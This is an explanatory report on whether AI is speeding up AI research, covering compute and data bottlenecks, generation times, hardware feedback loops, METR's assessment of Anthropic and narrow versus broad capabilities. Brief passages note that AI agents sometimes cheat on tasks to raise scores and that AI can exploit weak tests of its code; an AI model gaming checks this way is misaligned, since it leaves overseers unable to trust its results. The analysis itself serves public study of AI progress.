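More efficient algorithms would not by themselves remove the compute bottleneck on experiments. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the largest training runs more powerful in the same proportion, so experiments have to be more powerful too to be informative. Learning the same things from smaller experiments would help more. A company that can trust experiments at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand times as many as it could at full scale, but this is a one-off gain unless the experiments keep getting smaller.

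Researchers already use very small training runs to predict how larger ones will perform. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions, and that some algorithmic progress may need no experiments. A large AI workforce might be most useful here, since working out how to predict a large system's performance from a small test is itself a research problem. Nobody has shown how far such methods can improve. If they stop improving while the stock of chips stays fixed, adding more AI researchers will not increase the number of useful experiments.

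### Computing power for training

Some past inventions became valuable only because companies had ever more computing power to use with them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, the improvements and the transformer design itself made training only about eight times more efficient than with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced.

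Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to 2023 levels of computing power and combined it with other estimates.

| Source of the gain from 2012 to 2023 | Estimated gain in training efficiency |
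|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic measure. At the scale of a small experiment, progress over the whole period might have been only about 20-fold. Chips improved faster, since Moore's law gives a gain of about 32-fold in ten years.

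Some algorithmic progress depends on growth in computing. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and its advantage over older networks kept growing as companies trained larger models, even when nobody improved the design. If the supply of computing stopped growing, these gains would stop too. New inventions might also be harder to find, because a method that works well only at large scale can look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing growth may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

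However, a company with a fixed stock of chips would still have the enormous number it has today, so it could use a new design that works best at large scale as soon as someone found one. Freezing the stock would stop old inventions from becoming more valuable, but not prevent new ones. The switch to transformers makes up 72% of the gains on the logarithmic measure, so progress might come in occasional jumps separated by long periods of small refinements. If an AI workforce found the next such design quickly, it could set off a burst of progress without any more chips. If it didn't, millions of researchers refining the existing design might achieve surprisingly little.

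The experiments behind these figures were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, the numerical values a network learns in training, and the 2023 estimate extends the trend to far larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better tuning might improve the LSTM's results. The earlier estimate is 6.5 times their total, a gap that could reflect better data or many small improvements they did not test. They did not cover the methods that teach models to reason at length. They cite these methods as equivalent to ten times more computing in initial training, though the resulting models cost more to run.

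The measured pace of past progress depends on what new models are compared with. In one calculation, a series of ever larger models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, an older design, but stays twice as efficient as a standard transformer throughout. A fast historical trend is therefore weak evidence that today's systems will keep getting more efficient at the same rate, particularly if the baseline is an old design and the stock of chips is no longer growing.

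### Data and the fields that can check their own answers

AI systems also need data to learn from. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Experts can write extra examples for AI to imitate, but they may struggle once the AI is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly escaped this limit. An AI makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and the AI learns from the results. Programs can check formal proofs and run software tests quickly and cheaply, so the supply of training data depends mostly on computing power. AI research shares some of this advantage because an AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the new system learns faster. In biology, the agent might have to wait for a laboratory experiment,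 which may be expensive and produce results that are hard to interpret.

Cunningham and colleagues also mention a more optimistic argument, that most algorithmic progress lets AI learn more from the same data. If that remains true, a limited supply of text need not slow progress. But it would help less where the data has never contained the necessary information, such as knowledge that people can't easily put into words or that applies only to one workplace.

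For this reason, data seem more likely to limit which abilities improve than to stop the acceleration. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI excel at work that no program can score. A system might far surpass people at mathematics and at making itself more efficient, yet remain worse than people at other things. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy.

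This would still leave some problems inside AI research. Researchers can easily measure whether a new method reduces a system's errors on a fixed test, but they may need months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents sometimes cheat on tasks. If thousands of agents competed to raise the same score, they might find ways to do so without making the next system better at research.

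### Why the generation time matters

A company can't benefit from a better AI system before building it. Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one turn of the feedback loop takes, and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

In those models, the rate of improvement is usually proportional to A raised to some power, where A measures AI's ability or efficiency. Ord writes this power as r, but "growth exponent" is a clearer name because it differs from the returns to research. In the Jones equation with full automation, the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever the returns to research are above 1. A then grows hyperbolically towards a singularity, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote, a line the curve approaches but never crosses.

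The equation has this result because it lets every improvement feed back instantly. If AI instead improved in rounds of three months, each adding A² to A, then A would grow from 1 to 2 after three months, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and to about 3.3 million after fifteen months. It would eventually overtake any exponential, because an exponential multiplies by the same number every round, while A would multiply by 2, 3, 7, 43 and then 1,807. But A would be finite on any given date, because only a finite number of rounds would have happened by then. If growth were continuous, at a rate of A² every three months, A would become infinite at the end of the first three months.

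A short doubling time does not change this. During the fifth round, A doubles almost eleven times, or about once every eight days, but the round still takes three months. A vertical asymptote depends on whether the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first round took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into six months, and A would become infinite even if each round added only 1.

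Ord concludes that an accelerating feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than any exponential but does not become infinite in a finite time. This kind of growth is easy to overlook because, in equations without delays, it occurs only for a narrow range of formulas.

The delay also matters long before anything approaches infinity. In Chan and colleagues' example of accelerating research, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes only two weeks, but they note that a large training run can take three months or more. The table below reworks their example, assuming that each AI system does all the research until its successor is ready and that none of its improvements help before then. The entries show how many times more efficient AI has become since it took over the research.

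| Generation time | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 13 | 1,900 | infinite since month 19 | infinite |
| Three months | 2.1 | 5.2 | 18 | 109 | 2,000 |
| Six months | 1.8 | 3.7 | 8.6 | 25 | 94 |

A three-month delay reduces the gain after a year and a half from 1,900-fold to 18-fold. Growth still accelerates, and the gain reaches about 2,000-fold a year later. In this example, the delay gives people more time to respond, but not much more.

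These delays are probably overstated, since a company doesn't have to train a new system from scratch for every improvement. It can train an existing model further or give it better tools. More efficient training could also shorten the runs, although a company might prefer to keep them at three months and get a more capable system. Whitfill and Wu mention an early example from 2025, when the DeepMind agent AlphaEvolve found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. At 1% per round, halving the generation time would take 69 rounds, so AI would have to do much better than that for this to matter.

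Ord also allows for very short loops. An AI might rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. At least one step in improving AI will probably take some minimum amount of time.

He thinks an intelligence explosion might therefore go through several phases. Progress would begin at its usual exponential pace and accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. Once the generation time could fall no further, progress might continue at a much faster exponential rate, then level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities. For example, if the shortest possible round took one month and each round made AI 30% more efficient, efficiency would rise about 23-fold a year, compared with about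 sixfold at the 4.5-month doubling time in Chan and colleagues' example.

So takeoff could be fast even without a vertical asymptote. Ord points out that making research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year, even with no further acceleration. His analysis is more useful as a warning about forecasts. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because slow growth may later speed up and fast growth may later slow down. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the later training that uses automatically checked answers.

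### Better chips, more factories and more revenue

Most of these limits assume a fixed stock of chips, but AI might also help design better chips, build more of them and earn the money to pay for them. Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion according to which feedback loops AI drives. An AI-technology explosion adds improvements in chip technology to the software intelligence explosion, and a full-stack explosion also includes chip production, with AI helping to build the factories and the machines inside them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an even broader "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained increase in the rate at which society's industry expands.

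Ord recounts a simple model of a hardware loop from 1985, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the research needed to keep making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and computers become infinitely fast after four years. In this model, the generation time does shrink towards zero. Ord considers the model instructive but impractical, because past improvements in chips have needed more and more researchers and money, and a factory can produce a new generation of chips only so quickly.

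*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several feedback loops together. In the model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and rising economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

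Improvements in software and chips together could sustain an intelligence explosion even if software improvements alone could not. In a simplified example, AI does all the research on both, and each doubling of total research effort doubles software efficiency 0.7 times and chip performance 0.5 times. Neither feedback loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, because both numbers are below 1. But the amount of AI labour depends on software and chips together, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

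Davidson and colleagues found that a singularity might not require much automation outside software. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They also found that tasks AI can't yet do need not prevent this, provided AI takes them over quickly enough. This resembles Tadepalli's result for software research and leaves the same gap in the evidence, since Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much they would hold back progress.

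Delays in physical production also make the six-year figure hard to take literally. The table below gives rough lengths for the different loops. The seconds, months and decades are Ord's examples, and the years that hardware usually needs for manufacturing and construction come from Chan and colleagues.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before AI benefits | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold around a model | The model runs again with the new software | Seconds |
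| The initial training of a model | Researchers test the method and train a new system | Months |
| Chip designs | Factories make the chips and data centres install them | Years |
| The number of chip factories | Builders construct and equip new plants | Years |
| The basic technology for making chips | Engineers develop a successor to today's most advanced method of printing circuits | Decades |

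If a new factory took two years to build, for example, six years would allow only three rounds of using one set of factories' chips to help build the next. This delay would rule out a vertical asymptote for the same reason a fixed training time would. Three rounds could still bring very large gains if each one greatly expanded production, and AI may also shorten the delays. It already helps with chip design, and better robots might speed up construction and manufacturing. But factories have to make the robots too, so the first few rounds would probably be the slowest.

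AI could raise the supply of chips sooner by making money. A company that sells a better AI system can spend the revenue on chips that already exist or are about to leave the factory, without waiting for better ones. This feedback loop doesn't require AI to do any research. However, a company can get more chips by outbidding another, which strengthens its own loop but doesn't increase the world's total supply. Increasing the total still depends on building new factories, and new power stations to run the data centres.

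The revenue loop also depends on how quickly customers adopt AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays at that stage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that growth in computing may run into limits on power, capital or the size of the economy. If spending on chips tripled every year, it would be 243 times as high after five years. AI companies could not fund that for long by taking a larger share of existing spending, so the economy would have to grow much faster. An AI that was very good at improving its own code but of little use to most businesses would be unlikely to produce that growth.

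## Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

AI could speed up AI research long before it can do all of that research itself, so an intelligence explosion should have some early signs. AI would be improving faster than it used to, partly because AI was helping. The evidence that progress has sped up is much better than the evidence about why, partly because AI companies keep most of the relevant data private.

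### The pace since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before. It dates this 90% acceleration to April 2024 and finds a smaller one, of 40%, in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and AI companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were not yet in wide use, so a new training method is a more natural explanation than help from AI.

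To examine the shape of the acceleration, Epoch AI also fitted several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. The ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023, and two separate straight lines predicted these three measures best. That pattern fits a single step up to a faster pace, whereas an already strong feedback loop should have made the line keep bending upwards. With only a few years of data, though, a gentle bend would be easy to miss.

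More recent ECI scores don't show a clear second step. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. These scores leave out a very important group of models, those that companies use internally and have not released.

METR's time horizon has risen even more steeply. *METR Time Horizons* gives the old estimate as a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. METR had suspected a faster trend since 2024 but had only six data points. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. It later corrected an error that had inflated recent results by up to 20%. Other estimates of the doubling time, including Anthropic's,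 are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year.

The individual estimates also became less reliable as they grew. METR first estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the upper end of its range was over 20 hours, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. METR thought the upper figure was probably noise from limited data. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least 16 hours".

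METR's time horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours because METR needs tasks that a system often fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Once a system can do most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any of them, and a couple of lucky results can move the estimate by hours. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026.

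It can also be misleading about how dependable a system has become. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. A company that wanted to leave its research to AI would care about this shorter horizon at least as much as the longer one.

### What AI companies report about their own work

Anthropic has published the most figures on how much AI helps its own researchers. In June 2026, it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Tom's Hardware lists two further results. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of how much a model can speed up training code, the speedup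 rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code rather than their quality. METR (2026) tried to estimate the true gain from it. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula implies that an eightfold rise in code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, that multiple falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

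The productivity gain could be higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis. But it could easily be lower, since AI may write longer code to do the same job. If Claude's code were twice as long as it needed to be, the real increase in code would be fourfold and the productivity gain only twofold.

Surveying engineers doesn't settle whether AI is speeding up AI progress. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, and cited research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

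Experiments will underestimate AI's benefit if people keep the tasks where it helps most out of the trial. When METR (2026) compared developers' work with and without AI, some developers avoided submitting tasks they would hate to do without it. One said that going back to working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

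Staff at Anthropic have also reported that Mythos makes them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this is a much stronger claim than writing code four times as fast. It means Anthropic would be equally well off giving up its AI if its staff could instead do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were real.

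Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to report how much research AI can do with less human help. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's count, people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The company hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

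The share of Anthropic's research that Claude does is not a measure of how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would still take 74% as long as before, so progress could be at most about 35% faster. Claude does help with the rest, so the real limit is higher, but the 26% figure alone isn't enough to work out how much higher. The same problem applies to extrapolations of Anthropic's line, such as one that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

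### A test for whether the acceleration could sustain itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a way to judge how strongly AI progress feeds back into further AI progress. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if a company stopped hiring researchers and adding chips.

They measure AI's ability in ECI points, and calculate that the acceleration sustains itself if one more point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. In their equation, improvements become about 2.7 times harder to find with every 6.5 points, so AI has to make research 2.7 times more productive over the same 6.5 points just to keep the pace steady. The factor of 2.7 is the mathematical constant e, whose natural logarithm is 1, and dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the threshold of 0.154 a point, or about 15%.

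The actual return seems to have been lower. Engineers have reported a fourfold speed-up since coding agents appeared, while the best AI systems gained about 16 ECI points. That is a return of about 9% a point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087). Over those 16 points, improvements would have become almost 12 times harder to find, so even with the fourfold gain in productivity, a company with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips would have ended up progressing at about a third of its original pace.

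The table shows the same calculation for other gains in productivity.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Final pace with staff and chips held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.3% | 17% of the starting pace |
| 4× | 8.7% | 34% |
| 8× | 13.0% | 68% |
| 12× | 15.5% | 102% |

The fourfold figure rests on what engineers report, so 9% may well be too high. If the true gain were twofold, the loop would be less than a third as strong as it needs to be. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising. If the first 8 points made research only 1.3 times as productive and the next 8 brought the total to four times, the return over the second half would be about 14% a point, just short of the threshold.

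The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how much AI's score rises when its algorithms improve, which nobody outside AI companies can measure well. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

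### METR's study of Anthropic

METR later saw some of this information. Its staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the following week. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

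The main published result uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models account for part of this result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report published with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it added newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. thezvi argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the newer models make that reading hard to maintain. Only Anthropic and its chosen evaluators can test these newer models.

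Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the staff who worked on the study agreed with the central estimate but disagreed about some of the evidence.

The estimate also changes a lot with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up, in which case a doubling at Anthropic would not imply a doubling across the industry. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

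To find out whether AI was responsible, METR first looked at Anthropic's training compute. Compute had been growing, but METR is confident that its growth had not sped up enough to explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

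The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9. METR could not observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so it inferred this from interviews, surveys and internal records. Employees told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and that the work it did entirely by itself had mattered less so far, though there were signs that this work would soon matter more.

In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This gain would pass the 15% test if it came over 16 ECI points, but Anthropic's models had improved by more than that, so the gain per point would be smaller. METR also treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole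 company faster by the same amount.

A doubling of the pace also does not show that the acceleration could sustain itself. Anthropic was still adding computing power at its usual rapid rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it did not show what would happen if that growth stopped. As a rough calculation, if software and computing power had each supplied half of the earlier progress, and the contribution from computing power stayed the same, software would have had to contribute 2.8 times as much as before to bring the overall pace to 1.9 times its earlier level. AI could have helped cause this increase while still depending on a growing supply of chips for experiments and training.

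### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders can't judge for themselves.

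Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was "hard to say exactly how much", and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

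Some of the conflicts of interest could bias the findings in different directions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors might like the idea of an AI that improves itself. But Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid acceleration could bring stricter regulation. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cunningham, lead author of the paper that proposed the 15% test, also works at METR, so the two lines of research are not entirely independent.

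At least one sign suggests that Anthropic's public statements had been too cautious. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because its models had begun to reach the limits of its most concrete tests. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

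The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### Why the loop may still be weak

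Many people who follow AI closely had expected a smaller speed-up. thezvi notes that METR's team did not foresee a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR had thought that a large speed-up would require some other input to grow remarkably fast, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on computing power.

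Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, which is much more pessimistic than the 15% test, where a return of 9% would have to rise by only about 70%. The two calculations are hard to compare directly because they use different evidence. But if the true return were a fifth to a tenth of the 15% threshold, AI would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 ECI points, rather than four times. That seems low compared with METR's conversion of Anthropic's code output, though not impossible if much of the extra code is padding. Naam also objects that real research is messier than benchmarks, and METR's study doesn't fully resolve this because its findings apply to well-specified tasks.

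The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each unit of progress is becoming more expensive. If spending on computing grows 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's did between 2022 and 2025, and ECI scores rise by the same number of points each year, then each point costs 3.7 times as much as it did a year earlier. Companies can keep increasing their spending at that rate only while investors and customers provide the money.

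Rising costs alone don't show that AI research isn't speeding up. A later ECI point may be worth far more than an earlier one. And if Anthropic doubled its pace without training compute growing any faster, each point needed less extra training compute than before. But Anthropic now also pays to run the AI agents that assist its researchers. To answer Garicano and Imas, it would have to include that expense and show that it is getting more progress per dollar of total research spending.

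Sceptics can also point to Anthropic's system cards, none of which reports a sustained doubling. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic drew a trend line through its earlier models' scores on its own index, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, a lead of about five months at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it, within the margin of error. One large jump might reflect an unusually large model.

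However, Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. Later cards also gave estimates closer to METR's 1.9. The Claude Opus 5.5 card, in September, estimated an acceleration of 1.5 or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card then estimated 1.7. These estimates share most of their data with METR's, so the rise from one to the next is not independent confirmation.

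Patel replies to the sceptics that AI research resembles mathematics. If he is right, the modest productivity gains from AI so far may be a poor guide to the next few years. An AI that can complete only nine of a proof's ten steps saves a mathematician some time, but one that can complete all ten may produce theorems as fast as its owner can run it. Similarly, once AI can take an idea for a better training method from the first experiment to the last, the productivity gain per ECI point could jump well above its past average.

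Like Christiano's comparison with mathematics, this comparison is weaker for ideas that need large experiments. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR also found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would halt progress within the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

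## Which kinds of work would change first

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled covers only well-specified tasks. AI research has many such tasks, more than most other jobs. AI could therefore improve very quickly at AI research but much more slowly at everything else.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by distinguishing narrow capabilities from broad ones. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, while broad capabilities raise economic output.

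The model measures each link in the feedback loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If A is algorithmic efficiency, AI research keeps accelerating without extra researchers or chips when:

(direct effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on narrow capabilities × effect of narrow capabilities on new improvements) > 1

This condition doesn't require broad capabilities, so an AI could keep getting better at improving itself while remaining of little use to a hospital or a building firm.

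For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum must stay above 1 after adding another term, which measures how their gain from each improvement in A changes as A grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the sum is 1.2 without this term and the term is −0.3, so the gain shrinks by about 19% with every doubling of efficiency. After ten doublings, the growth rate of efficiency would have quadrupled, while the growth rate of broad capabilities would have halved. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain could shrink like this if practical fields lack the data AI needs to learn them.

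They call the clean split between the two kinds of ability a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also reach other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and would have some effect on the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in broad capabilities.

AI may not even speed up every part of AI research. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and further improvements can never cut it by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress surges and then stalls until AI can improve the other process. They expect AI to help most with changes that are inexpensive to test, such as those that make a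 model cheaper to run. New kinds of network are harder to test.

### Why cheap checking helps

AI can learn from automatically checked attempts in fields such as mathematics and programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal logic, games, and factual questions with answers in a database.

How long a test takes matters as well as how much it costs. If each round of learning has to wait for the previous result, three years allow about 1.6 million rounds when a test takes a minute, 156 when it takes a week, and three when it takes a year. An AI can run many tests at once, but it still has to wait for the results before it can use them in the next round.

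An AI with a given error rate also saves firms more time, and changes the job more, when its work is quick to check. Suppose an AI gets 80% of its tasks right, and a person checks all its work and redoes the failures. If checking a task takes 5% as long as doing it, the person spends a quarter of the time the work used to take. If checking takes 60% as long, the person still spends 80% of that time.

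An answer can pass a check without being right. For example, AI can exploit weak tests of its code, and code that passes every test may still solve the wrong problem or be hard to maintain.

AI can also do some kinds of work well without automatic checks. It writes fluent essays, which no program can score reliably, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers can also train it with a reward model, a second AI that has learned which answers people prefer. This lets AI practise many more kinds of work, but a client may approve a legal opinion that wouldn't hold up in court. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the probability a model assigns to a known correct answer as its reward. This removes the need for a checking program, but somebody still has to supply the answer.

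### Whether skills carry over to other fields

In November 2026, Robin Hanson argued that even an explosion in AI's mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through the economy. He compared this to a country's choice about education. A country might do well by teaching its students only mathematics and then sending the best to learn its most important jobs, since people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well. But it would not get rich by training people mainly as mathematicians and selling their advice abroad, because world demand for mathematics is limited.

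Hanson bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same large set of specific skills faster and more reliably. Talent for mathematics would then be a sign of a brain that learns many things well, and training an AI to be superhuman at mathematics would not give it the other skills. On the opposing view, intelligence depends on a few general ways of learning, and an AI that mastered them could learn most jobs quickly. Yudkowsky's abrupt takeoff depends on something like this being true.

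Benchmark scores seem at first to favour the opposing view. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 versions of AI models that each had scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid professional work or complex tasks with software tools. Zhu used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden abilities that could explain why the same systems do well on many tests. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared, and the work-related benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models, but it uses scores from the same organisation, so it is not fully independent evidence.

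These correlations don't show that learning one field helps with another. An AI company usually improves its training for coding, science and office work at the same time, so a newer model would do better at all of them even if no skill carried over. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Epoch AI also cautions that comparing models released years apart makes benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

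There are signs of separate abilities too. Zhu predicted scores on the work-related benchmarks slightly better with several factors than with one, though one factor did better under some prediction methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second, smaller pattern in which models are good at tasks that require acting on their own but weaker at vision and mathematics. This pattern is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models often show it.

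Training experiments are better evidence, because researchers can change what a model learns and keep everything else the same. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained some copies on mathematics or general questions with automatically checked answers, and others on open-ended conversation scored by a reward model. The table shows the copies' scores in per cent.

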